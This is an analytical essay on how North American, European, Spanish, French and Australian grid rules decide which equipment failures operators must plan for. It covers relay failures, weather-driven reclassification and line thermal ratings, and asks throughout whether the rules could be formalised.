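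Other extreme events include the loss of a whole substation, of every generator at a power station, or of a line of towers with three or more circuits. Planners also consider wide-area events, such as wildfires, hurricanes, a successful cyberattack or the loss of a gas pipeline that supplies many power stations. The last entry is "Other events based upon operating experience", which a program cannot enumerate. In a formal specification, extreme events would impose no condition on the grid, because it can cascade after every one of them and still comply if the planners have done their studies.

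### Three relay failures and the P5 category

Planners studying P1 events assume that the protection works. Relays measure currents and voltages, detect a fault and signal the right breakers to open, usually within a fraction of a second. If a relay fails, the fault persists until more distant equipment disconnects it, which can remove much more of the grid. NERC's *Protection System Single Point of Failure* (2009), an advisory to the industry, described three disturbances that each began with the failure of a single relay.

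In the Westwing outage of June 2004, an auxiliary relay on a 230 kV line failed. The western grid of North America lost about 5,000 MW of generation and could have collapsed entirely. In the Broad River disturbance of August 2007, seven generating units with a combined output of 871 MW disconnected, along with five 230 kV lines. In the PacifiCorp East disturbance of February 2008, four 345 kV lines disconnected, along with eight units that had been producing 2,803 MW. That disturbance also led to 447 MW of load shedding, including 200 MW for customers who had not agreed to interruptions.

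At Broad River and PacifiCorp East, the failed component was a lockout relay that was supposed to open the breakers and also start the timers that bring in backup protection if a breaker sticks. A single failure therefore disabled both the main response and part of the backup. The advisory recommended that companies fix such single points of failure when they found them.

NERC then surveyed the industry on how common the problem was. According to a summary by the law firm Balch & Bingham, *NERC Submits Report on Protection System Single Points of Failure* (2015), NERC concluded that the risk was not endemic but needed further action. The planning standard FERC had approved in 2013 already had a P5 category, but it covered only relays. The revision extended it to the communication links between relays, the battery supply that powers a substation's protection, and the control circuits that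 carry the relays' signals to the breakers. The battery is particularly important because its failure can disable all the protection in a substation, including the backup.

*TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, by Le and Kidney, explains that the revised category does not require anyone to install duplicates. Planners simulate the failure of each component that has no backup, and if the grid still meets the requirements, they can leave the component as it is. Some components are exempt if a control centre monitors them and would receive an alarm, because, according to Le and Kidney, monitoring reduces the risk to about the level of having a duplicate. The exemption brings a judgment about probability into a list that otherwise contains none. A program also needs records of which relays have duplicates and which batteries have alarms, and an ordinary power flow model contains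 neither.

Stricter versions were proposed but not adopted. An early draft would have required a timetable of measures if a three-phase fault combined with failed protection caused cascading, and NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2018) records an industry suggestion to remove that requirement. A second *Consideration of Comments* (2018), published that July, includes a question about a new category called P8, which is absent from the final standard. In 2019 FERC proposed to require corrective action plans for three-phase faults combined with failed protection. TPL-001-5.1 still classes these combinations as extreme events, which require only an evaluation.

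FERC approved the revision in January 2020. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), from the regional reliability body for Texas, tracks its phase-in. The new studies became compulsory in July 2023, and corrective action plans for P5 became compulsory in July 2025. The last part takes effect in July 2029, 25 years after Westwing. Planners may still revise those plans then, but the planned grid must continue to meet the P5 requirements.

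NERC is preparing a replacement, TPL-001-6, because FERC wants planning studies to deal better with wind farms, solar farms and batteries. New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records an approving vote in May 2026, and the final ballot closed in July. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives 4 November 2026 as the deadline for filing the new rules with FERC. When the standard changes, anyone who encodes Table 1 in software will have to update the program and repeat any proof that depends on the table.

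### Extreme heat and cold

A heat wave raises demand for air conditioning while reducing the capacity of transmission lines and the output of some power stations. TPL-001-5.1 mentions severe weather only as a possible cause of extreme events. FERC therefore ordered a separate standard in June 2023 and approved it in February 2025. NERC's new standard, TPL-008-1 (*Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*), applies to 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners in the United States, according to FERC (2025).

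Planners in each zone must test the future grid against one hot event and one cold event at least once every five years. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme in at least 40 years of temperature data, ranked by the three-day average of daily highs or lows. These rules define the starting states more precisely than "peak demand" does, although planners still choose which of the 20 to use and estimate how demand and generation would respond.

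The list of failures is much shorter than in TPL-001-5.1. It contains only P0, P1 and P7, and only contingencies at 200 kV and above. For P7, the highest voltage among the lost equipment determines whether the event qualifies, whereas in TPL-001-5.1 the lowest voltage determines how much load shedding planners may use. A program that used the same function for both standards would misclassify some events.

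The requirements are weaker as well. Planners must write a corrective action plan if the grid fails the test for P0 or P1 in the main hot or cold case. For P7, and for every category in the additional cases with altered assumptions, they only have to evaluate possible measures, and only if the study shows instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading. They may plan to shed load after a single P1 failure, without the 75 MW cap from footnote 12, but they have to document the alternatives they considered and ask regulators for feedback on the plan.

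The acceptable outcomes of losing one line therefore depend on the temperature, and TPL-008-1 permits more load shedding on the days when losing power is most dangerous. One reason to allow this is that keeping all customers supplied in such weather might require a lot of equipment that would rarely be needed. However, the standard does not state how likely or how large the resulting outages may be. Its first provisions took effect in April 2026, and planners have until April 2030 to complete the first assessment.

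## Listing the failures to survive: the European operating rules

Control rooms in the European Union follow a procedure under which each operator builds its own contingency list and must revise it as the weather and the condition of its equipment change. NERC instead gives planners a table of faults and the outcome it requires for each. The European Commission's 2017 operating regulation sets the principles, and the binding *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, gives the details.

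### Three classes of contingency

Article 3 of the regulation sorts contingencies by how much equipment fails and whether it fails for the same reason. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch, such as a line, or a single injection, such as a generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is either several simultaneous losses without a common cause or a loss of generation larger than the reference incident, the sudden imbalance used to size the grid's fastest reserves.

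| Class | Examples | Does the operator list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One line, transformer, generating unit or demand facility | Yes, with few exceptions |
| Exceptional | Two circuits on the same towers, two cables in one trench, everything that a busbar fault disconnects | Under certain conditions |
| Out-of-range | Two independent lines, two independent generating units | No |

The operators considered probability when they drafted the definitions, although the definitions do not mention it. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains its draft in the *Supporting document to the all TSOs’ proposal for the methodology* (2018). The document describes ordinary contingencies as likely enough to cover at all times, and out-of-range ones as too unlikely to cover under any conditions.

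A program could do most of this sorting if it had records of which circuits share towers and trenches. Some events would still fit two classes. If a dip in voltage disconnects many solar farms at once, ACER classifies the event as exceptional because the disconnections have a common cause. But the event also meets the regulation's definition of an out-of-range contingency if the farms' combined output exceeds the reference incident. Failures of two parallel lines on separate towers a short distance apart are also hard to classify. A forest fire can burn under both lines, which otherwise look independent, and ACER does not define "independent". Each operator has to apply the definitions itself to types of event that ACER's examples don't cover.

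### How a contingency gets onto the list

Ordinary contingencies go onto the list by default. An exceptional contingency joins them if a permanent factor makes it more likely, if a temporary factor does so for the time being, or if its consequences would be unacceptable. The list at time $t$ is therefore

$$C(t) = O \,\cup\, E_{\text{perm}} \,\cup\, E_{\text{temp}}(t) \,\cup\, E_{\text{cons}}(t)$$

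where $O$ is the set of ordinary contingencies and the other three sets contain the exceptional ones that qualify on each ground.

ACER calls these influences on likelihood "occurrence increasing factors". ENTSO-E's examples of permanent factors include unstable ground under a mountain line and salty air near the coast. Temporary factors include severe weather, floods, forest fires, maintenance on a busbar, digging near a cable trench and a known defect in one type of equipment. Each operator decides which factors are relevant to each contingency and when they apply, using its incident history where it has one.

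The European Commission requires operators to list an exceptional contingency when operational or weather conditions "significantly increase" its probability, but nobody has put a number on how large the increase must be. ENTSO-E explains that an increase is significant if it is large enough to change how the operator manages the contingency. This is circular, because the operator needs to know whether the increase is significant to decide how to manage the contingency. A machine could apply this rule only if somebody chose a threshold, such as a tenfold rise in the hourly failure rate.

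Listing a contingency because of its consequences is circular. The regulation defines the contingency list as the contingencies that operators simulate, but an operator can't know that the loss of two circuits would be unacceptable without simulating it first. In practice there must be a longer list of candidates from which the official one is chosen. The consequences also change with the flows, since two circuits that carry little power at night may be critical the next afternoon.

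Each operator also lists the loss of any single foreign element whose influence on its own grid exceeds a threshold, which it chooses from a permitted range. Neighbouring operators tell one another in advance which exceptional contingencies might qualify for listing, then send a notice when a storm or fire arrives. If an operator is worried about a double failure in a neighbour's grid that the neighbour sees no reason to list, the affected operators can agree to list it anyway, with a maximum cost for covering it.

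An operator that lists the loss of two circuits as one contingency has to keep the grid within its limits after both fail, and this still counts as N-1. The regulation calls the state of the grid after any such contingency an "(N-1) situation", even if a busbar fault has disconnected five lines. Engineers do not always follow this usage, and ENTSO-E itself refers to the simultaneous loss of several elements as N-k.

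The two-line example shows why operators might want some entries to be temporary. Suppose the lines from A to B share towers, and operators add the loss of both at once to the list during storms. If customers at B must keep their supply, the cost rises from $5,600 to $10,800 an hour. The extra $5,200 an hour comes to $520,000 a year if storms last 100 hours in total, or about $45.6 million if the entry is permanent.

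### Exemptions from N-1

Operators have several ways to avoid securing the grid against a failure, even an ordinary one. The simplest is to remove it from the list, which ACER allows for an ordinary contingency that "will never lead to" unacceptable consequences. ENTSO-E's examples are small customers, reactors and capacitors, which are excluded to save computing time. ENTSO-E also mentions the safeguard that no other operator may have the contingency on its list, but the corresponding paragraph of ACER's final text does not contain it. An engineer can probably judge at a glance that a small capacitor will never matter, but a proof would have to cover every state the grid might be in.

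Article 35(5) of the regulation contains a much larger exemption. Unless a member state decides otherwise, an operator does not have to comply with N-1 as long as the consequences stay local to its own control area. ACER's methodology adds the conditions that the imbalance between generation and demand must not exceed the reference incident and that the operator must be able to simulate the whole sequence of events after the failure.

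ENTSO-E describes how an operator could run this simulation. The simulation removes the failed equipment, applies remedial actions, and then disconnects whatever is still beyond its limits. It repeats the last two steps until nothing more disconnects. In one illustration, the loss of line A overloads lines B and C. A remedial action relieves B but not C, so the simulation disconnects C, and a small area loses power. ACER calls this a verifiable evolving contingency, a short cascade that the operator may accept because a model shows where it stops. If the simulation reaches no stable state, the operator may not accept the contingency.

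The triangle of substations at 300 MW could qualify. If the direct line fails, the simulation disconnects the two remaining lines because they are overloaded, the city at B loses its supply, and nothing else happens. If the rest of the interconnected grid is unaffected and the national rules accept a 300 MW outage, the operator may leave the flow where it is. But the regulation's definition of the normal state has no matching exemption, so a program that followed both provisions literally would report an alert state on a grid that complied with every N-1 requirement.

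With this exemption, the European rule becomes roughly

$$\text{for every } c \in C(t): \quad |\Delta P_c| \le P_{\text{ref}} \ \text{ and } \ \big(F(s,u,c) \in L \ \text{ or } \ F^{*}(s,u,c) \in A\big)$$

where $\Delta P_c$ is the imbalance after contingency $c$, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference incident, $F^{*}$ is the state after all further disconnections, and $A$ is the set of acceptable local outcomes. If $A$ is empty, the grid has to stay within its limits after every listed contingency. The larger $A$ is, the more customers an operator may leave exposed to a single failure.

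Operators can also extend $A$ across borders. Under Article 12 of the methodology, a group of operators may agree that certain contingencies on their lists need not meet N-1 if the effects stay inside their combined areas and are acceptable in each area. A regional coordination centre then checks for effects on operators outside the agreement.

An operator may also leave a failure uncovered because of cost. When an exceptional contingency qualifies only because of its consequences, the operator must consider whether the remedial actions would cost too much relative to the risk. ENTSO-E argues that a small chance of a power cut may be preferable to the certain expense of preventing it. The argument is reasonable, but applying it requires a value for the damage and a probability of failure. In the two-line example, suppose that losing both lines would cause $4 million of damage. Spending $5,200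 an hour to prevent it is worthwhile only if the hourly probability exceeds 0.13%, or about one failure a month. ACER prescribes neither a value for the damage nor a way to estimate the probability, although the methodology does call for operators to work towards probabilistic assessment.

Operators are also temporarily exempt from N-1 during switching sequences and while they prepare and activate remedial actions. After a failure they must restore the normal state "as soon as possible", but Article 35 sets no equivalent of the 30 minutes that FERC gives as the general maximum in North America. A proof would also need a numerical time limit, because without one the grid could remain exposed indefinitely while the operator prepared remedial actions.

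Most of these exemptions depend on which consequences are acceptable, but European law does not define "acceptable". ACER refers to national legislation or, where there is none, to the operator's internal rules. Two neighbouring operators can therefore apply the same regulation to identical equipment and reach different conclusions.

### The same kind of line in Spain and France

Ministerio de Industria, Energía y Turismo's *Criterios de funcionamiento y seguridad para la operación del sistema eléctrico* (2016), the security rules for the mainland Spanish grid, require the operator to consider the loss of both circuits wherever they share towers for more than 30 km. The threshold is 50 km for lines built or renewed from 2005 onwards. The rules also set limits on the acceptable outcomes, which are slightly looser than those for a single failure.

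| | After a single failure | After the loss of a long double-circuit line |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to customers' supply | None | None |
| Overload on lines | Up to 15%, for less than 20 minutes | Up to 15% |
| Overload on transformers | 10% in winter, otherwise none | 20% in winter, 10% in summer, 15% in other months |
| Lowest voltage on the 400 kV grid | 380 kV | 375 kV |

A computer could apply nearly all of this. The Spanish rules are stricter than the European classes in one respect. If recovery from a failure would take a very long time, for instance because a thermal power station would have to start up, the operator considers the simultaneous loss of an area's largest generator and one of the lines connecting the area to the rest of the grid. These two failures have no common cause, so the European regulation defines their combination as out-of-range, and according to ENTSO-E's explanation,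 operators never cover such events.

Economic concerns influenced the thresholds. The previous rules, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 1998), applied the 30 km threshold to every double-circuit line. According to *Acuerdo por el que se emite informe sobre la propuesta del operador* (2016), an opinion from the Spanish energy regulator CNMC, tests on a new interconnection with France showed that this threshold was one of the main limits on trade between the two countries. The operator proposed 50 km for newer lines. A 40 km line from 2010 therefore came off the list in April 2016, although the line itself had not changed.

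The operator had examined past failures and found that double-circuit failures were becoming rarer, that most had occurred on old lines, and that the rate on new ones was extremely low. CNMC accepted this, but its opinion contains no failure rates. If the risk is proportional to length and both thresholds represent the same risk, newer lines would have to fail 40% less often per kilometre than older ones. An association of electricity retailers wanted to ignore double failures on lines of any length unless the forecast weather made them much more likely. UNESA, which represented the large electricity companies, could not identify the technological advances that justified the change. It also pointed out that the companies did not know which lines were on the list. CNMC asked the operator to publish the lines on its website, but the rules the ministry approved a month later do not mention publication.

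The Spanish operator may also apply stricter criteria in special situations, such as bad weather or events of public interest. CNMC understood this to include double failures on lines below the threshold. Spain therefore relies on the operator's judgment for short lines, much as ACER does, but its fixed list always includes double failures on long lines, such as those with a shared stretch of 60 km, whatever the weather.

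The French definition of security is less specific. RTE's *Bilan sûreté 2024* (2025), the French operator's annual security review, says the grid should operate normally after a common event and have few incidents, none of them major, after an unfavourable one. If a major incident happens anyway, the operator should limit its consequences. The definition doesn't specify a length of line on shared towers or how many megawatts make an incident major. If losing both circuits on a 60 km line counts as an unfavourable event, the French definition allows some customers to lose power, whereas the Spanish rules would not allow any cuts.

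An incident in July 2021 offers some evidence of how RTE treated such a loss in practice. A forest fire started at about 13:30 in southern France, near two 400 kV circuits between Baixas and La Gaudière. ENTSO-E's *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021* (2021) reports that both circuits disconnected. The resulting overload disconnected another 400 kV line at 16:36. Three more lines disconnected almost immediately afterwards, separating Spain and Portugal from the rest of the continental grid.

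Nobody had told RTE about the fire, according to ENTSO-E's *CE SA Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021). A trade-press account, New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July*, quotes the investigators as finding that RTE therefore did not consider the dangerous conditions "in its N-1 security evaluation". The quotation suggests, but does not quite establish, that RTE covered the double loss only when it knew of a hazard. Under the Spanish rules, the operator would have covered it with or without a fire, provided the circuits shared towers over a long enough distance.

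Even the class of this contingency is disputable. ENTSO-E describes two parallel lines and calls their loss an N-2 incident, while EIC, a Catalan engineers' association, describes a single double-circuit line. If the circuits share towers, their loss is clearly an exceptional contingency. The European Commission also requires operators to list exceptional contingencies with a high impact on neighbouring grids, so this one might have belonged on the list regardless of the weather, unless the cost of covering it was disproportionate to the risk.

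For a formal specification, the three hours between the start of the fire and the separation matter more than the contingency's class. The set $E_{\text{temp}}(t)$ can contain only hazards that somebody has reported to the control room. An automatic controller with RTE's information could have satisfied N-1 for every contingency on its list that afternoon, and the two circuits would still have failed together.

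## Changing the list in storms and bushfires: Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid that connects the country's eastern and southern states. Australian rules require it to publish the criteria it uses when a fire or storm makes a double failure more likely, whereas in Europe each operator decides when such temporary factors apply. AEMO's criteria include distances, wind speeds and a points table for bushfires, so a computer could apply at least some of them.

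Under the National Electricity Rules, a contingency is credible if AEMO considers it "reasonably possible in the surrounding circumstances" and non-credible otherwise. According to AEMO's *Power System Security Guidelines* (2024), the unplanned loss of any single piece of equipment is generally credible. The loss of a busbar, of two lines at once or of several generating units is normally non-credible. AEMO considers only credible contingencies when it decides whether the grid is secure.

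The label also determines what AEMO may do in advance. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules, explains in *Enhancing operational resilience in relation to indistinct events* (2022) that AEMO can limit flows, direct generators and buy extra reserves to prepare for a credible contingency. For a non-credible one, it relies on existing reserves, load shedding and, in some cases, special protection schemes.

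When abnormal conditions make a non-credible contingency reasonably possible, AEMO reclassifies it as credible. The contingency list at time $t$ is then

$$C(t) = C_0 \,\cup\, \{c \in N : \text{AEMO considers } c \text{ reasonably possible at } t\}$$

where $C_0$ contains the contingencies that are always credible and $N$ those that normally are not. The rules don't attach a probability to "reasonably possible".

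### From hazard to constraint

AEMO first has to learn of the hazard. Network companies and generators must report threats to their equipment, the Bureau of Meteorology issues weather warnings, and a detection system locates lightning strikes, updating its data every second. During bushfires, the network company talks to the fire service and passes the information to AEMO, which does not contact the emergency services itself.

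AEMO then compares the information with its criteria. If it reclassifies a contingency, it notifies the market and, where necessary, adds a constraint to the program that sets power station output. When the threat has passed, it cancels the reclassification and removes the constraint.

Reclassification doesn't guarantee that nobody loses power. AEMO's contingency plans can include load shedding after the failure, although AEMO prefers switching lines or directing generators.

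### Bushfires

The published criteria originated in a fire that the operator did not act on. On 16 January 2007, bushfires in Victoria disconnected both 330 kV lines between Dederang and South Morang. AEMC's *Reclassification of Contingency Events* (2008) describes how other lines then overloaded and disconnected, splitting the grid into three islands. Victoria lost 2,200 MW of load, about a quarter of its demand, and full restoration took almost four hours.

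NEMMCO, the market operator at the time, had reclassified the loss of the same two lines during fires on 11 and 14 December 2006. It did not do so on 16 January, although its own incident report found that doing so would most likely have prevented the separation. NEMMCO justified the different decision by citing the fire's position, the vegetation and the way the towers carried the circuits. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) was not persuaded. Its *Request for Making of a Rule Relating to Re-classification of Contingency Events* says that these factors appeared to apply equally on 16 January.

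NEMMCO had also relied on advice from SP AusNet, which operated the lines, and that advice was inconsistent throughout the day. NEMMCO appears to have been waiting for a clear recommendation that never came. The rules at the time allowed NEMMCO to reclassify an event but did not require it to, and they set no criteria for doing so.

From October 2008, a rule change required NEMMCO to develop criteria, gather information itself and reclassify any event it considered reasonably possible. NEMMCO also had to inform the market while still deciding, and report on its decisions twice a year. AEMO's current points table has a row for each of the three factors NEMMCO cited in 2007. In the example below, a fire approaches two circuits on the same towers, in native bushland, on a day of extreme fire danger.

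| Factor | Points | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of fire information | 0 if only a website; 3 if the fire service confirms a threat | 3 | Conversation with the fire service |
| Direction and speed | 5 if the fire should reach the lines' corridor within an hour; 0 if it is within 5 km but the data are insufficient; −10 if it poses no threat | 5 | Network company's estimate |
| Circuits | 1 if on adjacent towers; 2 if on the same towers | 2 | Equipment records |
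| Fire weather | 3 if extreme; 6 if catastrophic | 3 | Bureau of Meteorology |
| Nearby vegetation | 0 for grass; 2 for native bush; 4 for plantations | 2 | Records or observation |
| Reconnecting lines | −2 if staff will reconnect a tripped line within five minutes; 3 if automatic reconnection is off | −2 | Network company's practice |
| Total | | 13 | |

AEMO should "consider reclassification" if the total is 13 or more. The fire in the example reaches that threshold only because somebody spoke to the fire service. It would score 10 if the only source were a website.

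Only a few of these inputs are facts that a program could look up. The fire's direction and speed, which carry the most weight in the example, are an estimate. The network company and AEMO can each add other risk factors and decide how many points to give them. Even then, the word "consider" leaves the decision open. Under a separate and much firmer rule, AEMO will reclassify the loss of the circuits if aircraft are dropping fire retardant on or over them.

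If nobody can tell which way the fire is moving, the example oddly loses five points in the table and scores 8. Yet at the 12 km/h that AEMO's own notes give for a severe forest fire, it would cover 5 km in 25 minutes. Network companies still supply most of the evidence and advise AEMO when to cancel, so the reform has not removed the dependence on them that the AER criticised after 2007.

### Lightning

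The lightning criteria, which apply to double-circuit lines, leave much less to judgment. AEMO counts a line as vulnerable if lightning has disconnected both its circuits at once within the past three years. If that has happened twice in three years, the line keeps this status until it has gone five years without another such failure.

AEMO reclassifies the loss of a vulnerable line as soon as lightning strikes the ground within 20 km of it. Between 20 and 40 km, it does so only if the storm is moving towards the line. It cancels the reclassification after 30 minutes without a strike within 40 km of the line.

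Suppose both circuits of a line failed together in a storm in March 2023 and have not done so since. In January 2026, lightning strikes 15 km from the line at 15:00, and AEMO immediately reclassifies the loss of both circuits. If the last strike within 40 km comes at 16:10, the reclassification ends at 16:40. If the same storm came in April 2026 instead, AEMO would take no action, because more than three years would have passed since the circuits failed together.

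A line with no double failure on record gets no protection, however close the storm, unless its owner has reported that its condition has deteriorated. The criteria will therefore usually miss a line's first double failure. Relying on the record may be sensible, since most lines without a double failure presumably withstand lightning well, but a proof based on the list would not cover that first failure.

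A program would also have to track which reclassifications are in force, because identical storm maps can produce different contingency lists. A storm 30 km away and moving off does not trigger a reclassification, but its strikes prolong an existing one.

The process still requires some judgment. AEMO ignores past failures caused by an event "far beyond what is usual", so somebody has to decide which failures those were. Where several double-circuit lines share a corridor, AEMO assumes that only one will fail at a time and chooses the one whose loss would be most serious. If information is missing, however, it assumes the worst case, which is safer than scoring an unknown as zero.

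### Wind and the South Australian blackout

A few lines have lower wind ratings than their region's standard. AEMO reclassifies the simultaneous loss of two or more of them when the Bureau of Meteorology has confirmed a severe wind warning for their district, the forecast exceeds a trigger level set by the network company, and the wind is imminent. For example, if the trigger for two such lines is 120 km/h and the Bureau forecasts gusts of 130 km/h from 14:00 to 18:00, AEMO adds their joint loss to the list for those four hours. The trigger and the forecast are numbers, but AEMO does not define "imminent".

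This works only when someone can identify the lines at risk. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged several transmission lines in South Australia. The faults caused a large loss of generation, and power surged in from Victoria over the Heywood interconnector until it disconnected. That isolated the state, its frequency collapsed and everyone lost power. The blackout lasted around eight hours (AEMC Reliability Panel, 2025) and cost an estimated A$367 million (AEMC determination, 2022).

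AEMO had not reclassified this combination of failures as credible. It believed at the time that it could reclassify a contingency only if it could identify the equipment involved, and nobody can predict which towers a tornado will hit. The AER thought the rules were more flexible. AEMO continued to reclassify identifiable risks as usual. Its *Reclassification report May 2016 to October 2016* counts 166 cases over those six months and concludes that AEMO applied its criteria correctly in 164 of them. Those criteria did not cover this combination of failures, so applying them correctly did not protect against it.

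### Protected events

From 2017, AEMO could also ask for a non-credible contingency to become a "protected event". The Reliability Panel, a body of industry and consumer representatives within AEMC, declares one if the benefits of preparing for the event exceed the costs. The only one it has declared, in June 2019, covered the loss of multiple transmission elements, and the resulting disconnection of generation, whenever forecasters expected destructive winds in South Australia.

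During such winds, AEMO had to limit imports over the Heywood interconnector to 250 MW. This left spare capacity for the surge that would follow a loss of local generation. An automatic scheme would also draw power from batteries or shed load if it detected the surge.

The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Revoking the South Australian Protected Event* (2023) notes that frequency is typically allowed to fall to 47 Hz after a protected event, but only to 49 Hz after a credible contingency involving the network. AEMO nevertheless aimed for 49 Hz in both cases, to avoid automatic load shedding and keep South Australia connected.

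A programmer could have misread even the trigger. The Bureau of Meteorology classifies gusts of 125 to 164 km/h as destructive, but AEMO (2023) explains that the protected event applied only above 140 km/h. A program using the Bureau's definition would have restricted imports at 130 km/h, although the declaration did not require it.

AEMO asked for the declaration to be revoked in April 2023, because a new line to New South Wales was about to change how power flowed into the state. Preliminary studies found that losing 500 MW of generation while imports were at their maximum could overload the new line. If that line disconnected, Heywood might disconnect too. AEMO had proposed limits of 430 MW on Heywood and 70 MW on the new line, but the declaration fixed the Heywood limit at 250 MW and set none for the new line. Changing the Heywood limit or adding one for the new line would have required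 a new declaration after a lengthy process.

The Reliability Panel agreed, and the protected event ended on 30 March 2024. The Panel acknowledged that a fixed declaration had given generators and traders certainty about the limits, and it asked AEMO to keep publishing them. The episode shows the risk of writing a safe flow limit into the rules of a formal specification, because a new line may make the number wrong even though the danger it guards against has not changed.

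### Events without named equipment

AEMO could give up the protected event because a broader rule had replaced it. AEMC's 2022 determination covers "indistinct events", such as major storms, widespread fires and cyberattacks, where nobody can reasonably identify the equipment at risk beforehand. Energy ministers had proposed a separate framework for these events. AEMC instead widened the definition of a contingency to include sudden changes in output as well as failures, and confirmed that AEMO may reclassify an event without naming the equipment.

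AEMO must follow its published criteria where practicable. It may depart from them if security requires, but must then publish an explanation. AEMC reasoned that the rules should never stop AEMO from dealing with a danger that nobody had thought to define.

The new criteria took effect on 9 March 2023. Twice in the following week, forecast winds probably met them but AEMO did not reclassify anything, according to its *Reclassification report Nov 2022 to Apr 2023*. No failures followed, and AEMO considered a repeat unlikely.

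An indistinct event can still be precise enough to simulate. For destructive winds in South Australia, AEMO can now treat the loss of up to 500 MW of generation across the state as a credible contingency, without having to predict which towers will fall. A program could test the grid against that loss, but it would also need a rule for dividing the 500 MW among power stations, because the location of the losses affects power flows.

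Other reclassifications contain no such number. On 15 November 2025, AEMO issued notices about severe weather in Queensland and New South Wales, which WattClarity's *(A first?) Severe Weather alert for the Queensland (and now NSW) Region* (2025) reproduces in full. In each, AEMO listed the forecast districts and reclassified an event "involving multiple plant" as credible. Neither notice names equipment, gives an amount of lost generation or announces a constraint. AEMO was still monitoring whether it needed to do more.

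An engineer would read these notices as a warning to be careful, but a program could not determine whether the grid was secure against the new entry. Nobody has specified what the grid loses, so the entry has no $F(s,u,c)$ in the N-1 formula. The hazard is nonetheless real. According to AEMC, wind and hail in South Australia and New South Wales in October 2024 caused 39 transmission structures to fail and cut off Broken Hill from the rest of the grid.

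### How often the list changes

AEMO still publishes its reclassification decisions every six months, most recently in August 2026, covering November 2025 to April 2026. Reclassifications have been frequent, especially in summer. AEMO's *Reclassification report Nov 2021 to Apr 2022* gives an average of 566 per summer half-year since 2013. The average for the winter half-year, May to October, was 229, but AEMO's *Review of Power System Reclassification Events* (2022) gives 373 for the same months of 2021, up from 333 the year before.

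AEMO's *Reclassification report May to Oct 2017* covers 209 reclassifications, of which 180 were for lightning and two were for bushfires. The failure being guarded against happened during two of the lightning cases and neither of the bushfire cases.

Two failures in 180 cases is about one in 90, which is roughly what "reasonably possible" meant in practice that winter. The sample is small, and the figure is not an hourly failure probability, because the reclassifications lasted for different lengths of time. It also excludes any double failures that AEMO had not reclassified when they occurred, which would matter most for judging whether the criteria were strict enough.

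### What a verifier would have to trust

A list that changes with the weather can still be part of a formal specification, as long as the rule for changing it is precise. If $h(t)$ stands for all the hazard information received up to time $t$, the rule for each normally non-credible contingency $c$ would be a function $g_c$, with

$$c \in C(t) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad g_c(h(t)) = 1$$

AEMO has already written most of $g_c$ for lightning. For bushfires, it has defined a score but leaves the final step to judgment. For widespread severe weather, someone would first have to define $c$.

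AEMO's freedom to depart from its criteria can invalidate a proof only if AEMO can leave out a contingency that the criteria would include. Adding contingencies is safe, because any plan that survives the longer list also survives the shorter one. A specification could therefore make 13 points a binding minimum and still let engineers add any other contingency that worried them.

Timing is harder to specify, because a secure grid can become insecure when AEMO reclassifies a contingency, even if its flows don't change. In the $5,600 plan from the two-line example, B would need another 130 MW from its own stations to survive the loss of both lines, which would take 65 minutes at 2 MW a minute. A storm moving at 60 km/h covers the 40 km from the edge of AEMO's outer lightning zone in 40 minutes, when B would still be 50 MW short. No controller could satisfy N-1 throughout, so the specification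 needs either a grace period or a rule that requires earlier action based on forecasts.

A verifier could check that a controller had calculated $g_c$ correctly and then secured the grid against everything on the list. But it would have to assume that $h(t)$ was accurate, including the strike locations, the wind forecast, the records of which circuits share towers and the network company's account of a fire. AEMO records each bushfire assessment, including decisions not to reclassify, so auditors could at least compare the reports with what happened later.

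Extending the worst-case assumption from the lightning criteria to bushfires would be a partial safeguard. If a fire with an unknown direction were scored as approaching, the example with missing data would score 13 instead of 8, and AEMO would consider reclassifying. But AEMO would also do so for many fires that never came near a line, and customers would pay for the restricted flows each time.

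## Setting the limits: how much current a line may carry

The two-line example assumed that each line could carry 100 MW continuously or 130 MW for 15 minutes. Such limits help define $L$, the set of acceptable grid conditions in the N-1 formula, and engineers must calculate them for every line. Heat often sets the limit, though voltage or stability sometimes sets a lower one. To find the heat limit, an engineer decides how hot the metal may get, assumes certain weather conditions, and calculates the current that would heat the line to that temperature.

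### Sag and lost strength

Metal expands as it warms, so a hot line hangs lower between its towers. If the line comes too close to a tree or a truck, current can jump the gap. The US National Electrical Safety Code sets minimum clearances, and some line owners add a margin. PJM operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and its *Guide for Determination of Bare Overhead Transmission Conductors* (2022) cites a recommended margin of three feet (0.9 metres).

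Heat can also weaken the metal permanently. Hardened aluminium begins to soften at 93°C, and the damage accumulates with every hour above that temperature. The effect depends on the conductor. Drake, a common type about 28 mm thick, has aluminium strands around a steel core that supplies 56% of its strength, so a 20% loss in the aluminium weakens the whole conductor by only 9%. According to PJM's 1973 figures, a Drake line with a limit of 130°C would lose no strength over 35 years, and one with a limit of 180°C would lose 8%. A small all-aluminium conductor with a limit of 120°C would lose 10%. Each owner therefore chooses its own maximum temperature based on the conductor, the clearances and the fittings.

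### The heat balance

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, publishes the usual method as Standard 738. At a steady temperature, a conductor loses heat as fast as it gains it:

$$q_c + q_r = q_s + I^2 R(T_c)$$

On the left are the heat carried off by the air, $q_c$, and the heat radiated away, $q_r$, both in watts per metre of line. On the right are the heat from sunlight, $q_s$, and the heat from the current $I$ in a conductor whose resistance $R$ rises with its temperature $T_c$. Setting $T_c$ to its maximum and solving for the current gives the rating:

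$$I_{\text{rated}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R(T_{\max})}}$$

Wind enters through $q_c$. The standard has separate equations for still air, light winds and stronger winds, and takes whichever gives the most cooling. The equation for light winds is

$$q_c = \left[1.01 + 1.35\left(\frac{D V \rho}{\mu}\right)^{0.52}\right] k K (T_c - T_a)$$

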